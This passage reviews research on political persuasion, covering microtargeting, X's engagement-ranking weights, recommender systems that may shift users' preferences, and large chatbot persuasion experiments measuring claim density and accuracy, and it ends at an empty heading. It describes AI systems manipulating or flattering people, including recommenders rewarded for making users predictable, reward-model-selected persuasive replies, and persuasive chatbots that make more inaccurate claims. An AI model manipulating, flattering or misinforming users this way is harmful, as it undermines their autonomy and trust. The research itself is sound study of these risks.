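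The researchers replied that this was extremely unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across studies with different methods. In the first two studies, both audiences saw both advertisements, so neither a better advertisement nor a keener audience could alone produce the pattern. But selection could still have worked differently for each combination of audience and advertisement, and only random assignment would rule that out. The researchers encouraged others to repeat the work with newer Facebook tools that allow random assignment.

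### Targeting in politics

Beauty products are an easier case than politics, where most people already have a side. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested political targeting directly in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Choosing messages to suit the recipient could help, but using one attribute worked as well as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values, as MIT Sloan reports. The benefit varied considerably between the two main policies they studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment with a different kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News: "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works."

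This result counts against Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch. If targeting by one attribute persuades people about as well as targeting by several, a campaign has little use for thousands of data points. It can often get that one attribute from a voter file or by asking voters at their doors.

Average effects could still hide larger effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on social media concentrates too much on averages. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but mobilised some subgroups differently from others. A campaign that raised turnout among one party's supporters and lowered it among the other's could change the result even if its average effect was zero. In the 2020 US presidential election, though, such differences were probably modest even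 for a large digital advertising campaign.

Knowing about the targeting seems to give people little protection. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), researchers used a language model to judge which of 1,552 real British political advertisements would appeal to people high or low in openness. Some participants saw a pop-up warning before the targeted advertisements, but the advertisements kept their persuasive advantage. This supports premise 3 of the worried argument, that people cannot easily resist influence they have detected, although the advantage may have been small.

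### Language models with personal data

Cambridge Analytica could sort voters into clusters, but people still had to write an advertisement for each cluster. A language model can write a different message for every person. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) call the possible combination of automatic personality prediction and automatic writing a "manipulation machine". They found in four studies that political advertisements tailored to personality had an advantage over untailored ones.

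Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether personal data makes a debater more persuasive. People debated either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and some opponents received demographic information about the person they were debating. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials. Without it, GPT-4's lead over people was too small to distinguish from chance.

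A lead that just passes a statistical test may be nearly the same size as one that just fails it, so these results do not show that the data made the difference. A more direct test compares the same model with and without the data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, did this for written messages by giving GPT-4 each participant's details. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), most AI treatments also moved attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. A much larger study in *Science* in 2025 found that personalisation had a small effect.

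The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI cannot personalise effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and they thought later systems might do better.

Two studies of donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) suggest some reasons why the results conflict. In both studies, some people received a message personalised for somebody else, and these messages raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalised messages beat generic ones only in the second study, where the writers and recipients were probably better matched. In the formula's terms, a wrong guess makes a message less persuasive, so personalisation helps only when the guesses are good enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. An experiment that compares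 matched with mismatched messages will also find a larger effect than one that compares matched with generic messages, even if people respond in the same way.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive a message seems from how much it changes attitudes. It describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations. A tailored message might therefore get better ratings without changing more people's minds.

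These explanations are still tentative because the evidence is thin. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages, and hardly any measured the psychological processes behind persuasion.

Predicting a trait better than humans can does not by itself give a system superhuman influence. A system can judge extraversion better than a friend can and still lack a message that works much better on extraverts than on everyone else. Cambridge Analytica also could not tell from its scores which argument would move a particular voter. To learn that, a system would have to observe how people react and adjust accordingly, which is closer to what a social media feed does.

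## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Most large social media platforms use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Experiments on whether this ranking changes political views have found small effects in some cases and none in others.

### How a feed is ranked

When a user opens the app, the platform ranks posts in four steps.

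1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and shows the highest first.

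If p1 to pk are the predicted probabilities and w1 to wk are the weights, the third step is:

score = w1p1 + w2p2 + … + wkpk

Twitter, since renamed X, published the weights it used to rank posts in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done this before. Twitter did not release the trained models that make the predictions, so outsiders could not use the published code to tell why a particular user had seen a particular post.

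The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the published weights. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted 75. Negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", counted −74, and reporting the post counted −369.

Suppose that two posts compete for the top of a woman's feed. One is a friend's photograph of a birthday cake. The model predicts a 20 per cent chance that she will like it, a 2 per cent chance that she will repost it and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply. The other is a stranger's claim that people in her city are too lazy to work. For this post the chances are 4 per cent for a like, 2 per cent for a repost and 5 per cent for a reply. Counting only these three actions, the scores are:

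cake = 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

insult = 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.715

She is five times as likely to like the cake, but the insult scores nearly three times as high because a reply has 27 times the weight of a like. The formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one. Predicted negative feedback lowers a post's score. If there were also a 0.3 per cent chance that she would click "not interested" on the insult, its score would fall to 0.49. It would rank below the cake only if that chance exceeded about 0.6 per cent.

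The weights multiply predictions about what one user will do, not counts of what other users have done, so one person's report does not cancel hundreds of other people's likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted analysis of X's more recent code, points out that rare actions also need large weights to have any effect on the score.

### Changes at X since 2023

X released a new version of its feed-ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed every hand-designed feature. A model based on Grok, the language model associated with X, now predicts a user's reactions from her history of likes, replies and shares. X describes a system that still combines posts from followed accounts with posts from the rest of the platform and ranks them by a weighted combination of predicted actions.

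By August 2026 the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A like still counted 0.5, but a reply now counted only 5, and copying the post's link counted 20. X had also begun to count the time it expected a user to spend looking at a post, at 0.004 per second. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving this out, because people often stare at things they would never choose to share.

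X's ranking algorithm gave weight to replies, which had probably been rewarding anger. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* described a study of 715 X users who had filled in a questionnaire about their values. Researchers compared each user's algorithmic feed with a feed of the accounts that user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The study did not measure whether seeing these posts changed users' beliefs.

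Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger), so X had given more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He claimed that ragebait had fallen sharply, but Engadget's writer had not noticed a drop.

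According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The system also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. If the woman and her friend follow each other, the cake post now scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30, while the stranger's insult scores (0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05) × 0.75 = 0.20. These scores omit reposts, which are equally likely for both posts. The company has reversed the order by changing a few numbers, although the posts and the woman's predicted reactions are the same.

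### Russell's argument about predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that a program rewarded for clicks can get more of them either by learning what a user likes to click on or by changing the user so that her clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, in which case the program might learn to make its users more extreme. It could learn this without being programmed to, just by trying different sequences of posts and repeating those that got more clicks.

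The argument depends on how far into the future the program's reward counts clicks. Suppose that a user clicks on 10 per cent of general news stories and 8 per cent of angry partisan posts. After seeing 20 partisan posts, she becomes partisan enough to click on 15 per cent of later ones. Over 100 posts, general news would get 10 clicks and partisan posts would get 13.6 (1.6 from the first 20 and 12 from the other 80). A program that maximised the chance of the next click would always show her general news, while one that maximised the total would show her partisan posts from the start.

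Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what a recommender system showed them. Systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period had an incentive to shift preferences in ways that made users easier to satisfy. The researchers then penalised shifts outside a range they had defined as safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the system's interference. With this penalty, systems could avoid the manipulative behaviour and still produce engagement.

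The simulations show that the incentive can work as Russell described if people's preferences change the way the simulated users' preferences did. They are not evidence that real preferences change this way, because the researchers chose the rules for how the simulated users changed.

X's published formula is also closer to the short-sighted program in the example, because it scores a post by what the user will do with it. A company could still get the long-term result by accident. If it tested two versions of its ranking for several months and kept the one people used more, it might select a version that had changed its users, without knowing why it worked. None of the experiments below measured whether a feed had made people more predictable, so that part of Russell's argument remains a hypothesis for deployed systems.

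### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested ranking algorithms by turning them off for some users. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. A random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

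Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

Researchers have disputed what this experiment compared. During the study, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group, whose feeds were still ranked by the algorithm. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

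The study is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, because the emergency changes do not undermine the random assignment. Facebook's normal algorithm might have had political effects that the emergency version did not. But this probably does not fully explain the null result, because a later experiment on X, run in a summer without a national election, also found no political effect from turning the algorithm off.

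### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the ranking of hostile political posts, whereas turning an algorithm off changes many things at once. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, without X's cooperation. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

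The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that the 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down the feeds of one group and added them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds. The first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23 per cent more.

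Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in warmth, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison makes two points sound large mainly because the national average moves slowly. The study also does not show whether the shifts would last. Participants felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder while using one with more, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

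Reordering the feeds had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. The researchers concluded that a platform could probably demote hostile posts at little cost to its business. That may be too optimistic, because a week is a short time to measure whether people lose interest in a platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what happened when people switched in either direction. They randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

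Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm moved several opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

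Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so a lack of participants can't explain the result. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists they did not yet follow, and some users then followed them. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so activists whom a user found and followed through the algorithm keep appearing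 after the user turns it off.

The researchers tested this explanation by checking what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. Participants given the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in these feeds than those who were not.

However, the two halves of the experiment involved different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people had to choose the chronological one, and those who did were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the algorithm. The effects also seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

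### How the results fit together

If an algorithm mainly affects people by leading them to follow new accounts, an experiment that turns it off will miss most of the effect. Guess and colleagues studied people who had already used ranked feeds, many of them probably for years. Three months of chronological feeds changed the order in which they saw posts, but did not replace their accounts and friends with the ones they would have had without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook did find political effects. In one, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

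The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed reduced uncivil language on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues altered only hostile posts, which may explain why they found an effect on affective polarisation and the other two studies did not. Opinions on current events may also change more easily than feelings about a party, which are often decades old.

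The trials were short compared with the years that people spend on social media. Effects could accumulate over that time, or they could fade as people got used to the feed or lost interest in it, so we can't estimate a ten-year effect by scaling up a seven-week one.

A more basic limitation is that all three experiments changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else kept theirs. Suppose politicians learn that engagement ranking gives insults more attention than policies, and they start to write more insults. People in both the treated and control groups would read these politicians' posts and might become more hostile. The experiment would find no difference between the groups, even if the algorithm had made politics worse for everybody. The German radio study had the same limitation, since it compared areas within one country.

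A null result from an experiment on individuals can't rule out a community-wide effect of ranking, though this doesn't show that one exists. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the people who write the posts, and only the platforms can easily do that.

### Influence without an intending author

A ranked feed can influence people politically without anyone wanting that result, whereas RTLM's broadcasters wanted their listeners to kill and Cambridge Analytica's clients wanted votes. In the earlier example, the stranger who insulted the woman's city may not know she exists and may only have wanted to amuse his followers. The engineers who set the weight on replies may have wanted more conversation. After months of such posts, the woman could come to dislike the other party without anyone having planned it.

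The results on X are compatible with this kind of influence. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says that the changes in attitude may be a by-product of a system that maximises attention. The posts that attracted the most engagement happened to be more conservative in that setting, and a different platform or country might produce the opposite tendency. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes a similar but more critical argument. It says that X's model acquires a preference for right-wing content from data in which emotional and insulting posts get a disproportionate share of reactions, and that this preference is no longer written into the code.

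The owner's politics are another possible explanation. Elon Musk bought Twitter the year before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment and later endorsed Trump. The researchers say their results depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under previous owners. Musk's views are therefore less likely to be the only cause of the tendency, although they could have strengthened it.

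Not intending a harm also excuses people only until they learn of it. Once Bier and his colleagues knew that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait, keeping the old weights would have been a decision. The same incentive can arise outside social media when developers train chatbots on users' approval, as with ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025.

A feed that shows someone insults because she can't resist answering them exploits a weakness, and so manipulates her, even if every post is sincere and nobody intends to manipulate her. But much of what ranking does is harmless or useful. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, the algorithm also showed people more entertainment, which many users presumably wanted.

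### Reach, personal data and visibility

Feeds have a much larger audience than any chatbot experiment. Half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, and a quarter call it their main source, according to figures cited by Gauthier and colleagues. About 21 per cent of American adults use X. But people pay less attention to a feed than to a conversation. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the typical participant spent 19 minutes a day on X and saw 94 posts.

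The platform has a record of what each user has clicked on, replied to and watched, which predicts the next click better than a personality score does. It also adapts much faster than a broadcaster can. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X can reuse a set of ranked posts for three minutes, then normally calculates new scores. But the system can only choose among existing posts, so if the woman has a particular doubt about immigration that nobody has written about, the feed has nothing to show her about it.

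The experiments that found political effects measured shifts of about 2 points on a 100-point scale after a week and about 5 to 7 percentage points on particular questions after seven weeks. Neither study tracked people's opinions afterward to see how long the effects lasted. One way they could last is through accounts that people started following during the experiment, though people can also unfollow them.

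The order of posts in a feed is much harder to challenge than a public post, which anyone can reply to. Two neighbours may see different feeds, and neither knows which posts the platform has ranked too low for them to reach. About 74 per cent of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. To study this kind of influence, independent researchers had to ask hundreds of people to install software that recorded what appeared on their screens.

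## Chatbots instructed to argue politics

Unlike a ranked feed, a chatbot can respond to whatever a person has just typed. Since 2024, researchers have run several large experiments in which chatbots argued for a political position. The chatbots usually moved opinions further than advertisements do. The results conflict on whether conversation itself adds much to the effect. The tactics that changed opinions most were also not the ones that got the most people to act.

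### 707 British political issues

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 issues, including healthcare, immigration and housing. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once.

Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, and then talked to a chatbot that argued for the position. Conversations could last 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7, or about 9 minutes. Participants then rated the position again, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average across versions of the experiment, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Among people who had initially disagreed with its position, the shift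 was 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more. The message alone therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Some of the remaining third may come from the extra material in a nine-minute conversation rather than from the chatbot's ability to answer objections.

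A month later, the researchers again questioned people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained. That is about 3 to 4 points, more than the immediate effect of a television advertisement for a presidential candidate.

### Model size, training, prompts and personal data

The study was designed to find out what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. One possibility was size, which the researchers measured by the computation used in a model's initial training. To isolate its effect, they gave models that anyone can download the same further training in conversation. Ten times more computation added 1.8 points of persuasion within this group and 1.6 points across all the models.

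Larger models were not reliably more persuasive among those that companies had finished training themselves. The further training that companies give a model after the initial phase, by methods they mostly keep secret, seems to matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though outsiders believe the two are the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

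Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The effect of two versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, had been 7.3 points, and this method added 2.3. It made the smaller version about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group without much money could build such a system and avoid any restrictions that large companies impose. The gain for the companies' own models was only 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no detectable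 effect.

Instructions made about as much difference as the reward model did. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two methods psychologists have recommended did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. These methods may still work well when people use them. A listener who thinks a machine has no sympathy for her may not respond when it asks about her experiences.

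Personal data added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried giving the chatbot a participant's initial rating and reasons, and training models with details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. This estimate is more precise than those from earlier microtargeting experiments, but it measures only the value of the extra data, because every chatbot could also use what the participant typed during the conversation.

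The researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be under the most favourable conditions by selecting the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Most people feel more strongly about a presidential candidate than about a planning policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for the main candidates in three national elections. In the American experiment, which ran from August to November 2024, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial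 intelligence* (2025).

Participants rated their preference between Trump and Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversations, those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where 1,530 people took part and the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. It was 9.9 points in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

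These gaps are not comparable with the 9.4 points in the British study, because each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If the two chatbots in each study were equally effective, each one moved opinion by about 5 points in Canada and about 1.5 in the United States.

One explanation for the smaller American effect is that voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. Lin and colleagues found support for this in another, smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts on a less familiar subject, a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without strong views, people who had talked to a chatbot that favoured the measure ended 22.7 points more supportive than people who had talked to one that opposed it. Kalla and Broockman likewise found that ordinary campaigning had larger effects on ballot measures than on general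 elections.

Some people also changed how they said they would vote, which helps answer one referee's objection before publication that a small shift on the scale might mean little. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who intended to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4. The chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at strengthening supporters' preferences. Among supporters, they raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points.

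According to one of the referees' reports, which *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), about 34 per cent of the American effect remained after 41 days. The proportion was similar in the British study, but the American effect was much smaller to begin with, so only about 1 point of it remained.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that chatbots persuade people largely by supplying a lot of information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

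The instructions that produced more claims also tended to shift opinions more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. The reward model increased the number of claims most in the models it made most persuasive. Across all versions of the experiment, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75 per cent among the companies' own models.

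In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 in the others. If each claim added 0.3 points of persuasion, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

This mechanism fits older evidence that people of all political views tend to shift their beliefs towards new information. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN changed some of their beliefs in the same way. A chatbot can also produce relevant facts faster than a human persuader, who might remember three statistics about housing and need an evening to find twenty more.

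But a large number of claims also makes an argument harder to check. If a conversation with 25 claims lasts 9 minutes, the listener gets a new one about every 20 seconds. At that rate, the listener can reject them all, or accept them because there seem to be so many, but has little time to inspect them. Persuasion in the narrow sense requires that inspection.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot's replies longer or more confident, which could explain some of the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, but there were so few instructions that the true figure could be almost anywhere between 0.09 and 0.99.

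Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by telling some chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the opposing Canadian chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4, and the gap between the Polish ones fell from 9.9 to about 2. Removing personalisation in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use information, but it did not make the models more persuasive overall. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of people persuaded fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The other three models each gained less than 2 points, which could be chance.

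The results are compatible if much of the effect depends on facts but adding more facts doesn't always help. One untested explanation is that newer models already use plenty of evidence when simply told to persuade, so telling them to use more could make their replies tedious.

### Accuracy

Most of the claims the chatbots made in the British study were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with access to web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

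The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. The reward model lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

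In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. These conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a person in one of them received about seven inaccurate claims, while a person in an average conversation received about one.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information. It made inaccurate claims slightly more often than a model told to use facts, but was no more persuasive. When two versions made the same number of claims, the one with more inaccurate claims did not persuade more people. More likely, a model asked for many facts runs out of ones it can reproduce correctly, and the listener can't tell which claims are accurate.

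If that is right, carelessness about facts would barely make a persuader less effective, though lying would not help. A company that trains a chatbot only to change opinions might unintentionally get one that misinforms people. The trade-off is not inevitable, because training on the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points, though it did not increase persuasion. The newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from spring 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

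Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to rely on facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots that supported the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the candidate on the left. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models "know". Language models learn from existing text, so if the text favouring one candidate contains more errors, a chatbot arguing for that candidate will repeat more of them.

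Biased fact-checking could produce the same result. The researchers used an AI system to check the claims, but they also had a politically balanced group of people rate some of them, which makes bias a less likely explanation. In any case, the errors did not noticeably weaken the arguments. One referee complained that the researchers had not explained why accuracy was unrelated to persuasiveness.

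### Chatbots and advertisements

In the American election experiment, the chatbots changed voting intentions by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated the effect of a single television advertisement in the 2016 campaign at 0.7 points, so the chatbots were two to three times as effective. These effects are all small, and they come from different elections and groups of people. One referee argued that the chatbots' effects would be close to those of human campaigning after correction for multiple comparisons (testing so many outcomes that some look significant by chance). Such a correction affects the certainty of a result but not its size, and the main effects in the published study survived it. But the referee was right that comparing separate experiments provides only weak evidence for a claim about advertisements.

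Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos within one experiment. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, or watch a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots and the campaign video argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The campaign video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, was the most persuasive chatbot at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive at 18.8.

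The experiment also covered a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage to 15 dollars an hour. Chatbots that argued against it raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the researchers used a similar advertisement from an earlier study for comparison. After adjusting for differences between the participants in the two studies, they estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points. This result supports the one on immigration, but it is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to the chatbot or the advertisement.

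A second experiment, in November 2025, brought the total number of participants to 19,145. It tested newer models, included no advertisement, and had chatbots argue both sides of each issue, always against the participant's view. Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Even the video in the first experiment had a far larger effect than advertisements for presidential candidates usually do. This is partly because Chen and colleagues divided people into supporters and non-supporters, so a person who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted as a new supporter. Many people also have no settled opinion about tuition fees. The subject of a message may therefore matter as much as whether a chatbot or an advertisement delivers it.

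The chatbots also had more time than the advertisements. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, too many for a one-minute video. The experiment shows that one conversation persuades more people than one viewing of an advertisement, but not that a chatbot would do better than several minutes of advertisements, which is closer to what a voter sees in a campaign.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding, but Argyle and colleagues compared different messages from a language model, whereas Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with an advertisement made by people. A model's generic message could be much more persuasive than the advertisement, even if conversation added little.

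The conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues is more direct, since both studies compared a conversation with a static message. The British study was larger, and its tens of thousands of responses allowed the researchers to detect a gain of 3 points that a smaller study might miss. Argyle and colleagues also used the interaction for a different purpose, to encourage people to think the issue through for themselves, while the most successful British chatbots used it to supply facts. Deep canvassing, which also asks people to do much of the talking, was one of the least successful methods in the British study.

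Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An earlier study by Chen's group used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in a setting much like that of the 2025 experiment. Better models may explain part of the change in results, though the studies also differed in other ways.

### Petitions and donations

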